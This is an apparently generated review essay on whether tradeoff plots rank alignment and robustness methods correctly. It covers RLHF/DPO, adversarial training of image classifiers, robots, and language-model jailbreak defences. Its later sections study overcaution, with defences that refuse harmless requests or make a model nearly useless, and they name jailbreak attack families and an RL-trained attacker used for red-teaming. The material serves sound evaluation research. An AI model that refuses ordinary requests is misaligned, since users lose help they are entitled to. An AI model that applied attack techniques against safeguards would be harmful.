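A reward model trained on a set of preference pairs can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, so it may seem odd that training through one can outperform DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same functions as policies.

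They then tested this on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss throughout so that only the data differed. Offline training used the human preference pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online training. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

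The researchers matched the number of training steps, so extra steps don't explain the result. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and the policy then only has to search among behaviours that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO has to search among all behaviours. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

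Whether a method trains on fresh responses may matter more than whether it is DPO or PPO. That would help explain why offline DPO lost to PPO on safety data, iterated DPO closed part of the gap, and online DPO beat PPO in the 2025 benchmark. It doesn't fully explain the programming results, where both PPO and iterated DPO used test cases to judge responses.

### Equal curves, different outputs

If reward and KL captured everything that matters, two methods with the same curve would produce equally good responses. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, have a possible counterexample. Their method, KLQ, learns to predict the eventual reward, minus the KL penalty, from each choice of token. It writes that prediction as

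$$Q(s,a) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} + V(s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $\tau$ is the penalty weight and $V$ is the value of the text so far. Improving the predictions therefore changes the policy automatically.

Brown and colleagues compared KLQ and PPO on summarisation and conversation, using a one-billion-parameter model, and found very similar reward-KL curves. Yet GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses on both tasks at every KL penalty weight they tried. They suggest that KLQ generalises better because it handles the KL penalty in a more principled way, but they did not test this.

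The evidence is limited. The judge saw 32 prompts per task, with each pair of responses in both orders. If the two orders add little independent information, an 80% confidence interval around an even result extends about 11 points either side. The same prompts were also used for every penalty weight, so the consistency across weights is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment suggests that judges can distinguish methods that can't be told apart on the plot, but it needs to be repeated on a larger scale.

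### How good could a curve be?

A plot of several methods doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimate the best attainable curve without training anything. They draw $n$ responses from the starting model, score them as $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and give each a weight $w_i$ in proportion to $e^{r_i/\beta}$, with the weights summing to one. The optimal policy's reward and KL divergence are then approximately

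$$\hat{R} = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\hat{R}}{\beta} - \log\!\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2, and that $\beta = 1$. The weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the average reward rises from 1 to about 1.58 at a divergence of 0.27 nats. Repeating the calculation with other values of $\beta$ traces the whole curve.

The researchers applied this to a safety task with Zephyr-7B and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With 10,000 responses per prompt, the largest attainable gain in reward was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, the best GRPO run 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08. DPO also fell well short of the limit. PPO's maximum gain ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 across its 13 settings, so tuning mattered here too. Best-of-n came so close to the limit only by drawing almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical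 for a deployed model.

An estimate like this can settle whether a weak curve reflects poor optimisation or a limit that no method could exceed. It would have shown how far PPO was from the best possible result on film reviews. It works only over a limited range, because the estimated KL can't be higher than $\log n$, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000 responses.

The estimated limit can't show whether the reward is right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which people compare refusals only with refusals and helpful answers only with helpful answers. A reward model could fit every comparison perfectly and still be badly wrong about when to refuse, and the estimated limit would contain the same error.

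If a developer has a more trustworthy score for the same responses, they can average it with the same weights to predict how well the optimal policy would do on that score. But the prediction doesn't apply to a trained model that has drifted away from the optimal policy. The DPO model that wrote meaningless code had probably moved to responses that its starting model would almost never produce, and samples from the starting model could not have revealed that shift.

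## Does a better accuracy-robustness curve give a safer image classifier?

Image classifiers are easier to score than language models because each test image has a correct label, so researchers don't need a judge model. A developer who relies on the plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy hopes the classifier with the better curve will also make fewer mistakes in use, including on new photographs and under attacks nobody planned for.

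### Why robustness can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the tradeoff can come from the data, in which case no training method could remove it. Its example is a task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number that averages $\eta$ in class +1 and $-\eta$ in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1.

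When $\eta$ is small, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but the average of thousands of them is very informative. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make a classifier that works this way fail. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a +1 example brings their average to about −0.03, which is typical of a −1 example. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same change can't flip its sign.

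A classifier that used only the strong feature would be safe from this attacker but only 95% accurate. To reach 99%, a classifier must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. They disagree in the 5% of ordinary examples whose strong feature is wrong, and a classifier with a 1% overall error rate must get at least four-fifths of these right. After the attack, they disagree in the 95% of examples whose strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so it gets at most a fifth of these examples right, or 19% of the total. In the remaining 5%, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong class.

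In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier has a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. If clean accuracy drops to 95%, robust accuracy can also reach 95%. More training data would not change this frontier.

The proof covers an invented dataset, and photographs may behave differently. Many researchers assume that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs, because people seem to be both. Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features that machines use. They also found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy with the full datasets but could raise it when training data were scarce, most clearly on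 handwritten digits.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the tradeoff into a setting that a developer can adjust. An attacker succeeds on an image for one of two reasons. Either the classifier was already wrong about it, or the classifier was right but the image lay so close to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, that an allowed alteration could push it across. The robust error is therefore the sum of a natural error and a boundary error:

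$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

Their method, TRADES, has a term in its training objective for each:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong labels on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for an image and an altered copy, regardless of the correct label. Raising the weight $1/\lambda$ moves the classifier along the curve towards robustness. The table shows part of the sweep that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, with alterations limited to an $L_\infty$ size of about 8/255.

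| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 | 51.9 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 31.1 |

Early increases in the weight on robustness gain much more robust accuracy than they lose in clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points and loses 1.2. With a larger network and a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy. Both figures were higher than those of a standard adversarially trained classifier, which had 87.3% and 47.0% under a similar attack.

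### The undefended classifier missing from the plot

Researchers usually compare a new defence with earlier ones. Many use the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which evaluates defended classifiers with AutoAttack. This comparison shows which defence performs best, but not how much accuracy a developer loses by using any defence at all.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated the loss in clean accuracy for all 186 defended classifiers on the leaderboard. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy was, on average, than that of three undefended references: the best classifier on record, one with the same or a similar architecture, and one with exactly the same architecture. The last column is calculated from Bunzel's averages.

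| Dataset and attack limit | Defended classifiers | Gap to best | Gap to matched | Gap to exact match | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 35% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 15% |

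The gap to the best classifier overstates the accuracy lost to defence, because the best classifiers often also have stronger architectures. The matched gap is closer to what a developer would lose by switching to adversarial training. But for 94 of the 184 classifiers with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. Removing these approximate matches hardly changes the CIFAR-10 results, but it cuts the CIFAR-100 gap by 3.5 points and leaves only 10 CIFAR-100 classifiers. The accuracies of the undefended classifiers also come from different papers with different training recipes, so the gaps are rough even for exact matches.

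Subtracting the same best accuracy from every classifier on a dataset leaves their order unchanged, so comparisons between two defences still stand. The gaps from that best accuracy matter for the earlier decision of whether to use a defence at all.

Suppose an attacker alters a share $a$ of the images and an undefended classifier gets all of those wrong. If the defence costs $G$ points of clean accuracy and has a robust accuracy of $R$, it reduces the total number of mistakes when

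$$a\,R > (1-a)\,G, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a > \frac{G}{G+R}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the matched gaps. On ImageNet, an average defence would be worthwhile only if attackers altered more than about 15% of the images. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. But an attacker who can choose which mistake the classifier makes may do far more harm than random errors would, and a defence could then be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

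### Data, architecture and computing power

A defence with an ordinary training method could also lead on the plot because its developers used a larger network or more data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that the top entries on public leaderboards differ in architecture and training time, and that some add hundreds of millions of synthetic images to their training data.

Pan and Yao reran 21 versions of adversarial training with the same architecture and schedule and no extra data. Most were fast methods, which save time by creating each altered training image in a single step. On CIFAR-10, the ten best had AutoAttack accuracies between 48.5% and 50.5%. Standard multi-step training reached only 44.3%, but adding weight averaging, a generic technique that keeps a running average of the network's weights, raised this to 50.5%, the highest result. This 6.2-point gain was about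 three times the 2-point range among the ten best methods.

The plot also leaves out training time. In a little over a third of the winner's training time, a fast method, LIET, reached 80.7% clean and 50.0% robust accuracy, slightly below the winner's 82.4% and 50.5%. A developer with a fixed budget might do better with LIET and a larger network. Pan and Yao used only small networks, so their results don't show which method would be ahead in that case.

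The strength of the test attack can also change which defence looks more robust. Under a simple ten-step attack, the SSAT method had 52.4% accuracy and standard adversarial training had 48.4%. Under AutoAttack, with the same limit on alterations to the image, SSAT fell to 38.3% and standard adversarial training to 44.3%, so a curve plotted from the ten-step results would have favoured the weaker defence.

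### Attacks outside the threat model

Someone attacking an image classifier or a language model can use a method that the defenders never considered. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this called ImageNet-UA, which has six attacks that developers are asked not to train against. One limits the total change to the pixels, another warps the image, and a third alters it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The others add fog, snow or a striped texture, placed to do the most damage.

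For each attack, Kang and colleagues added up a classifier's accuracy at six strengths and divided the total by the best total they could reach by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as one trained against the attack. The table shows some of their results for 100 ImageNet classes, with the average over the six unforeseen attacks in the last column. Attack limits are in colour steps from 0 to 255.

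| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against $L_\infty$ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

$L_\infty$ training at limit 8 is 3 points better than $L_2$ training on both axes of the usual plot, clean accuracy and robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks. But it is 8.5 points worse against unforeseen attacks. A developer who expected a variety of attacks and chose by the plot would have picked the less safe classifier.

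Similarly, raising the limit in $L_\infty$ training from 8 to 16 improves the $L_\infty$ score by 6.5 points but lowers the unforeseen score by 4.7. Kang and colleagues think heavy training against one kind of alteration fits the classifier to that kind at the expense of others.

The $L_\infty$ score is still useful for detecting whether a classifier has any defence. Up to limit 4, both scores rise together, and every adversarially trained classifier in the table has more than twice the unforeseen score of the ordinary one. But the $L_\infty$ score misleads developers who use it to choose among strong defences, which is how they use a leaderboard.

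The plot can also make a useful method look weak. AugMix trains on images with random alterations mixed in and uses no attacks. It raised the unforeseen score of one ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2, but the $L_\infty$ score only from 2.7 to 6.1. Adversarial training achieves a much higher unforeseen score, but AugMix's gain is still large, and it came with no loss of clean accuracy.

Training against both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks gave little further benefit, with a best unforeseen score of 50.9. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, their perceptual training did clearly better than $L_2$ training against five unseen attacks. Readers could use their plot to identify the safer classifier because its robustness axis measured robustness to those unseen attacks. The plot would be less reliable for an attack unlike all five.

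### When an alteration changes the correct answer

Robust accuracy depends on the assumption that no allowed alteration changes what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption fails on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at alteration limits researchers were using.

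In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on this 3 to withstand any change of up to 20 pixels. The training objective penalises every answer except "3" on every image within that limit, including the 5. If the training fully succeeds, the classifier will call the 5 a 3. A researcher measuring robust accuracy will keep the original label and count "3" as correct, so the mistake raises the score.

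A tighter limit would exclude the 5, but it would also exclude harmless changes to more than 20 pixels, such as specks in the background, which an attacker could then use. This happens because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how different two images look. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

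To measure the effect, they altered each of 100 test digits towards the closest digit of another class. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4, where 1 is the difference between black and white, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 altered images. When one of the researchers made the alterations by hand, this level of agreement was reached for 88% of the images.

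On images whose label had changed, the defended classifiers agreed with people less often than an undefended one. At a limit of 0.3, the undefended classifier gave the new label 33% of the time, and a classifier adversarially trained at that limit never did. At 0.4, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 51% of the images. A defence called Binary-ABS agreed with them on only 8%, although its published robust accuracy at that limit was 60%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers with limits from 0 to 0.4, and found that robust accuracy rose with the limit while agreement with people fell.

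Even a classifier with a mathematical guarantee often disagreed with people about altered digits. A correct proof showed that no attacker within a limit of 0.4 could push its accuracy below 87%, but the proof measured accuracy against the original labels. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits that the researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

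These mistakes don't show up in clean accuracy because ordinary test sets contain few such images. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and a classifier can do well on them using cues that people wouldn't use. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and barely changes under small alterations. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the classifiers closer to people, but with large limits they still did worse than the undefended classifier.

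It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs. A limit of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 colour steps, while the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to resist such large changes. They expect the problem to spread as defences improve, and cite a case in which a change of 16 steps made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. Defences have since improved, and by 2024 the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison withstood AutoAttack on 75% of images at the 8-step limit. A developer who now moves to larger limits should check with human viewers that the altered images still show the same thing.

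### A test on a robot

The classifiers above label one image at a time, but a robot acts on a continuous stream of outputs, and a few errors at the wrong moment may matter more than the average error rate. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network detects hand gestures that switch the robot on or off, and a second uses laser scanner data to set the driving direction.

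The gesture network was trained with $L_\infty$ limits of 0, 1 and 2 colour steps and run through seven scenarios, including harsh sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask. Clean accuracy fell from 98.4% with no defence to 92.8% at a limit of 1 and 71.9% at a limit of 2. Misread gestures wrongly switched the robot on or off twice with no defence, twice at a limit of 1 and 18 times at a limit of 2.

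For the driving network, they used a generalisation of adversarial training that enforces a rule over a whole set of possible scanner readings. The rule was that the robot must never drive forward when something is within 20 centimetres. They compared ordinary training with training under three increasingly strict versions of this rule.

| Training of the driving network | Clean accuracy (%) | Scenarios completed, out of 7 |
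|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 7 |
| Safety rule, level 1 | 76.8 | 5 |
| Safety rule, level 2 | 73.4 | 4 |
| Safety rule, level 3 | 53.2 | 0 |

Clean accuracy fell along with performance, so the plot would have given a developer some warning, but it was a poor guide to how much the loss would matter. Losing 5.6 points did no visible harm to the gesture network, while losing 7.9 points left the robot unable to get around boxes or along a narrow hallway. At levels 1 and 2, the driving network failed only when moving forward, in situations close to those the safety rule covers. An average over all test readings can't show that the errors are concentrated there.

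The trials measured only how much the defences worsened normal driving, because nobody attacked the robot during them. The undefended driving network completed every scenario, yet Lechner and colleagues could construct a scanner reading that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The defended networks were immune to such attacks. Whether a defended or undefended robot is safer depends on how likely an attack is, and seven scenarios are too few to estimate precisely how much the defences worsen normal driving.

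*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with 456 models on three tasks, to see whether newer techniques would change the conclusion. In one task, a network steered a simulated car using a camera. Larger networks and vision transformers, a newer architecture, crashed less under strong adversarial training, as earlier research on image datasets had suggested. But a smoother activation function, which similar research had recommended for robustness, made the driving worse.

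No network drove safely at the larger attack limits. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night scenes, which were absent from the training data. Across the three tasks, the accuracy lost to adversarial training was about ten times the improvements from the new techniques. The driving networks had fewer than 8 million parameters, and much larger networks might lose less accuracy.

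### Which changes preserve a ranking

The ranking of defences on an accuracy-robustness plot tends to stay the same on another dataset of the same kind but to change under a new kind of attack, as results on ImageNet-UA showed. The ranking also only weakly predicts accuracy on photographs from a new source.

The best evidence on whether the ranking holds across datasets comes from Pan and Yao, who repeated their whole CIFAR-10 comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. The order was broadly the same. LIET and weight-averaged standard training were among the top three by AutoAttack accuracy on all three datasets. One of the exceptions was severe. NU-AT came second on CIFAR-10, with 50.1%, and last on the other two. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. A developer who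 repeated the training a few times on the new dataset would have noticed the problem.

Robustness to attacks also carries over to some accidental damage. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains why this should hold for random noise. An attack within a given distance is the worst change of that size, so a classifier that withstands it will also withstand random changes of the same size or smaller. The argument doesn't extend to kinds of damage that the attack can't produce.

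*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) evaluated 6,466 network architectures, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, on 15 kinds of image corruption. Architectures with higher robust accuracy tended to rank higher on every kind except contrast changes. This supports using robust accuracy to choose an architecture for adversarial training. It is weaker evidence for using it to choose a training method, because a better architecture may raise accuracy on clean, adversarial and corrupted images together.

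Performance under natural changes is harder to predict. These changes occur when photographs are taken by different people, or in different places or years, with no damage or attack involved. More accurate classifiers usually do better on such images, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measured effective robustness, which is how much better a classifier does than its ordinary accuracy would predict. It compared effective robustness under natural changes with effective robustness under artificial corruptions and attacks. The eight correlations it reports for differences between datasets ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, and six were below 0.4.

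Clean accuracy is a better guide than adversarial robustness to how a classifier will perform under natural changes in its images. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), accuracy under several such changes rises in a nearly straight line with clean accuracy across a wide range of classifiers. Robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks does not rise with clean accuracy in this way, because ordinarily trained classifiers have almost none, however accurate they are. If adversarially trained classifiers stay close to the line for natural changes, a defence that lowers clean accuracy by 8 points will also lower accuracy on photographs from a new source, where there are no attacks to justify the loss.

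## Do refusal and attack-success curves rank language model defences correctly?

Chatbot developers, like developers of image classifiers, want a system that withstands attacks and still works well for everyone else. Researchers have therefore adapted the accuracy-robustness plot to language models. They replace robust accuracy with the share of harmful requests that a model refuses under attack (100% minus the attack success rate), and clean accuracy with either the share of harmless requests that the model answers or its score on a test of general ability.

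Both axes are less precisely defined for language models than for image models. An image attacker can change the input only within a limit $\epsilon$, but nobody has a comparable limit for text, so researchers test against a few families of attack and the result depends on which ones they choose. A defence can also make a model less useful in several ways. The model may refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or answer them badly, and a plot that measures only one of these can miss the other.

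*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) has a typical plot. One axis shows how often a model withstood two families of automated attack ($s$), and the other shows how often it answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous ($c$). Each point is a separately trained model, and the models are ranked by the quadratic mean of the two scores, $\sqrt{(s^2+c^2)/2}$. The paper's own model came first with 0.930, ahead of a much larger rival at 0.909.

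This mean favours models that do well on one axis and poorly on the other. A model that refuses everything has $s = 1$ and $c = 0$ and scores 0.71, slightly more than a model with 0.70 on both axes. *SoK* (2026) reports two such defences, which cut attack success to zero but refused every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set that includes questions like "How do I kill a Python process?"

### An audit of 21 models

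In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones ($r = -0.032$). On the benchmark OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B was equally safe but refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones.

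They concluded that the two failures are effectively independent. But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata-7B. It refused 40.7% of harmless prompts, over three times as many as any other model, and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Without it, the correlation calculated from their published figures is about −0.40, in the direction a tradeoff predicts. With only 20 models left, that could still be chance.

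Measurement error may also have hidden a relationship, because the audit's two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal ($r = 0.990$) but poorly on harmful compliance ($r = 0.356$). The harmful prompts were plainly worded, so the audit doesn't measure how over-refusal relates to robustness under attack.

Other researchers have found a strong tradeoff. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports 0.84. The choice of harmless prompts may help explain the difference. Cui and colleagues used about 1,000 hard ones, each refused by at least three leading models. Such prompts may be especially good at revealing how cautious a model is.

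### Why separate models can hide a tradeoff

A model's position on the plot depends on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and how cautious it is when unsure. Making a model more cautious moves it along its curve. Separately built models also differ in how well they tell the requests apart, so they lie on different curves.

In the invented example below, each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmful requests answered.

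| Model | Lenient setting | Medium setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 9 / 2 |
| B | 4 / 16 | 8 / 10 | 15 / 6 |
| C | 7 / 24 | 12 / 16 | 20 / 10 |

Every model has a tradeoff, because a stricter setting means more refusals of harmless requests and fewer harmful answers. But suppose all three developers release the medium version. Across the released models, the two failure rates then have a correlation of +1, and an observer might conclude that reducing one also reduces the other. If B's developer acted on this and chose the lenient setting to reduce refusals, harmful answers would rise from 10% to 16%.

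If the developers had instead released A at the strict setting, B at medium and C at lenient, the correlation would have been −0.99. So the correlation across released models depends on which settings their developers chose, even when the underlying curves stay the same.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found a similar disagreement in real models. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot and 270 harmless counterparts. Violations and over-refusal were nearly uncorrelated across all the models (−0.099), but the correlation was −0.893 within the Claude family and −0.821 within Gemini. Each family had only seven models, and these were different releases, so the comparison only approximates sweeping one model through seven settings.

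In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two different mixes of training data. With one mix, a particular attack succeeded 21% of the time and the model refused 51% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. With the other, the attack succeeded 3% of the time and the model refused 80% of those prompts.

A plot of finished models can still help someone choose among them. On OR-Bench, for instance, Qwen-2.5-7B was a better choice than Llama-3-8B. But the plot doesn't show which developer had the better training method, since that requires comparing whole curves, ideally from the same starting model.

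### Training and testing on the same attacks

Even full curves can mislead if the attacks used for testing resemble those used for training. A model trained against one family of attacks may learn to recognise features peculiar to that family without getting better at recognising harmful requests. Attacks from that family then almost always fail, and the model refuses few additional ordinary requests because few of them share those features. It can therefore appear better than a model whose defence is more general but which blocks fewer attacks from this family. Similarly, $L_\infty$ training on images can look best when $L_\infty$ attacks are the only test.

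Park and colleagues built ASGuard to repair a weakness to one family of attack, and they described the result as a Pareto-optimal balance between safety and utility. On Llama-3.1-8B, that family's success rate fell from 42% to 8%. The repair partly transferred to two other families, whose success rates fell from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 13%.

Being Pareto-optimal is less impressive here than it sounds. The Llama results cover ten versions of the model. If we plot the targeted attack's success rate against the refusal rate on hard harmless prompts, no other version beats ASGuard on both axes, but the same is true of eight of the other nine, including the untreated model.

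In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training attacks more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model without showing it any known attacks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the requests that had got through. They tested the defended model on five families of attacks that were absent from training. The measure runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. The table shows their results averaged over two sets of 100 prompts.

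| Attack family | Untreated model | CHASE |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The average fell by 43.2%. PAIR, which adapts to the model's refusals over several turns, remained fairly effective. The translation score rose from 0.04 to 0.12 on one of the two prompt sets.

They then repeated the training with examples of PAIR attacks instead of their attacker's output. The resulting model did well against PAIR but much worse against most of the other families, and the average reduction was only 28.6%. A plot of results against PAIR alone would have shown this model at its best.

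Narrow training doesn't always fail in this way. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence trained only on plainly worded harmful prompts rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when training also included two families of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families, with no false alarms. A high score on familiar attacks therefore doesn't show whether a defence will stop unfamiliar ones, and only a test on unfamiliar attacks can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that 12 well-known defences were less robust than reported when the evaluation was adapted to each one.

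*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, LPA, that uses no harmful requests in training. It trains a model to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", while disturbing the model's internal activations to provoke the wrong answer. On Llama 3, LPA reduced the share of harmful requests that the model mishandled from 6.9% to 2.6%, averaged over several test sets. This shows that robustness can extend to harms absent from training. The results on those test sets compare LPA only with the untreated model, so whether it generalises better than training on harmful requests remains untested there.

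### Hidden costs on the usefulness axis

Le and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training (LAT), an earlier method that disturbs activations in the same way but trains on harmful requests and refusals. The table shows their results for Llama 2. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

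| Measure | Untreated | LAT | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate of any attack family (%) | 40 | 1 | 34 |
| MMLU (%) | 46.4 | 43.8 | 46.4 |
| GSM8K (%) | 24.4 | 7.7 | 24.3 |
| Score on harmless requests (%) | 78 | 13 | 79 |
| MT-Bench | 6.3 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

LAT made the model nearly useless for conversation and cut its mathematics score by two-thirds. On a tradeoff curve that measured capability only by MMLU, it would seem to stop almost every attack with a loss of 2.6 points. A multiple-choice exam may miss this kind of damage because the model only has to pick an option, not write a helpful answer.

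LPA avoided the collapse, but it also gave little protection on Llama 2. It refused 97.3% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, compared with 99.6% for LAT. Le and colleagues present this as better calibration, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

The other two defences also have drawbacks that some benchmarks miss. ASGuard left Llama's MMLU score unchanged at 68.2%, but refusals of hard harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 66.8%. CHASE refused none of 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, which Markasserithodi and colleagues reported as a 0% false-refusal rate. But it complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, and with 8% of those that asked about violence in games and other safe contexts. Its MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The researchers defend the refusals as a tradeoff for blocking framings that attackers often use, but a developer of a storytelling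 assistant would probably not accept that tradeoff.

The measure used for a defence's drawbacks can also change which defence looks best. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six models. The table shows four of the defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful requests were plainly worded, and the last column counts full refusals of ordinary requests.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered (%) | GSM8K (%) | Health questions (%) | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
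|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 81 | 53 | 1.6 |
| Self-Defend | 1.5 | 81 | 14 | 4.4 |
| LlamaGuard | 6.0 | 81 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0 | 81 | 53 | 42.9 |
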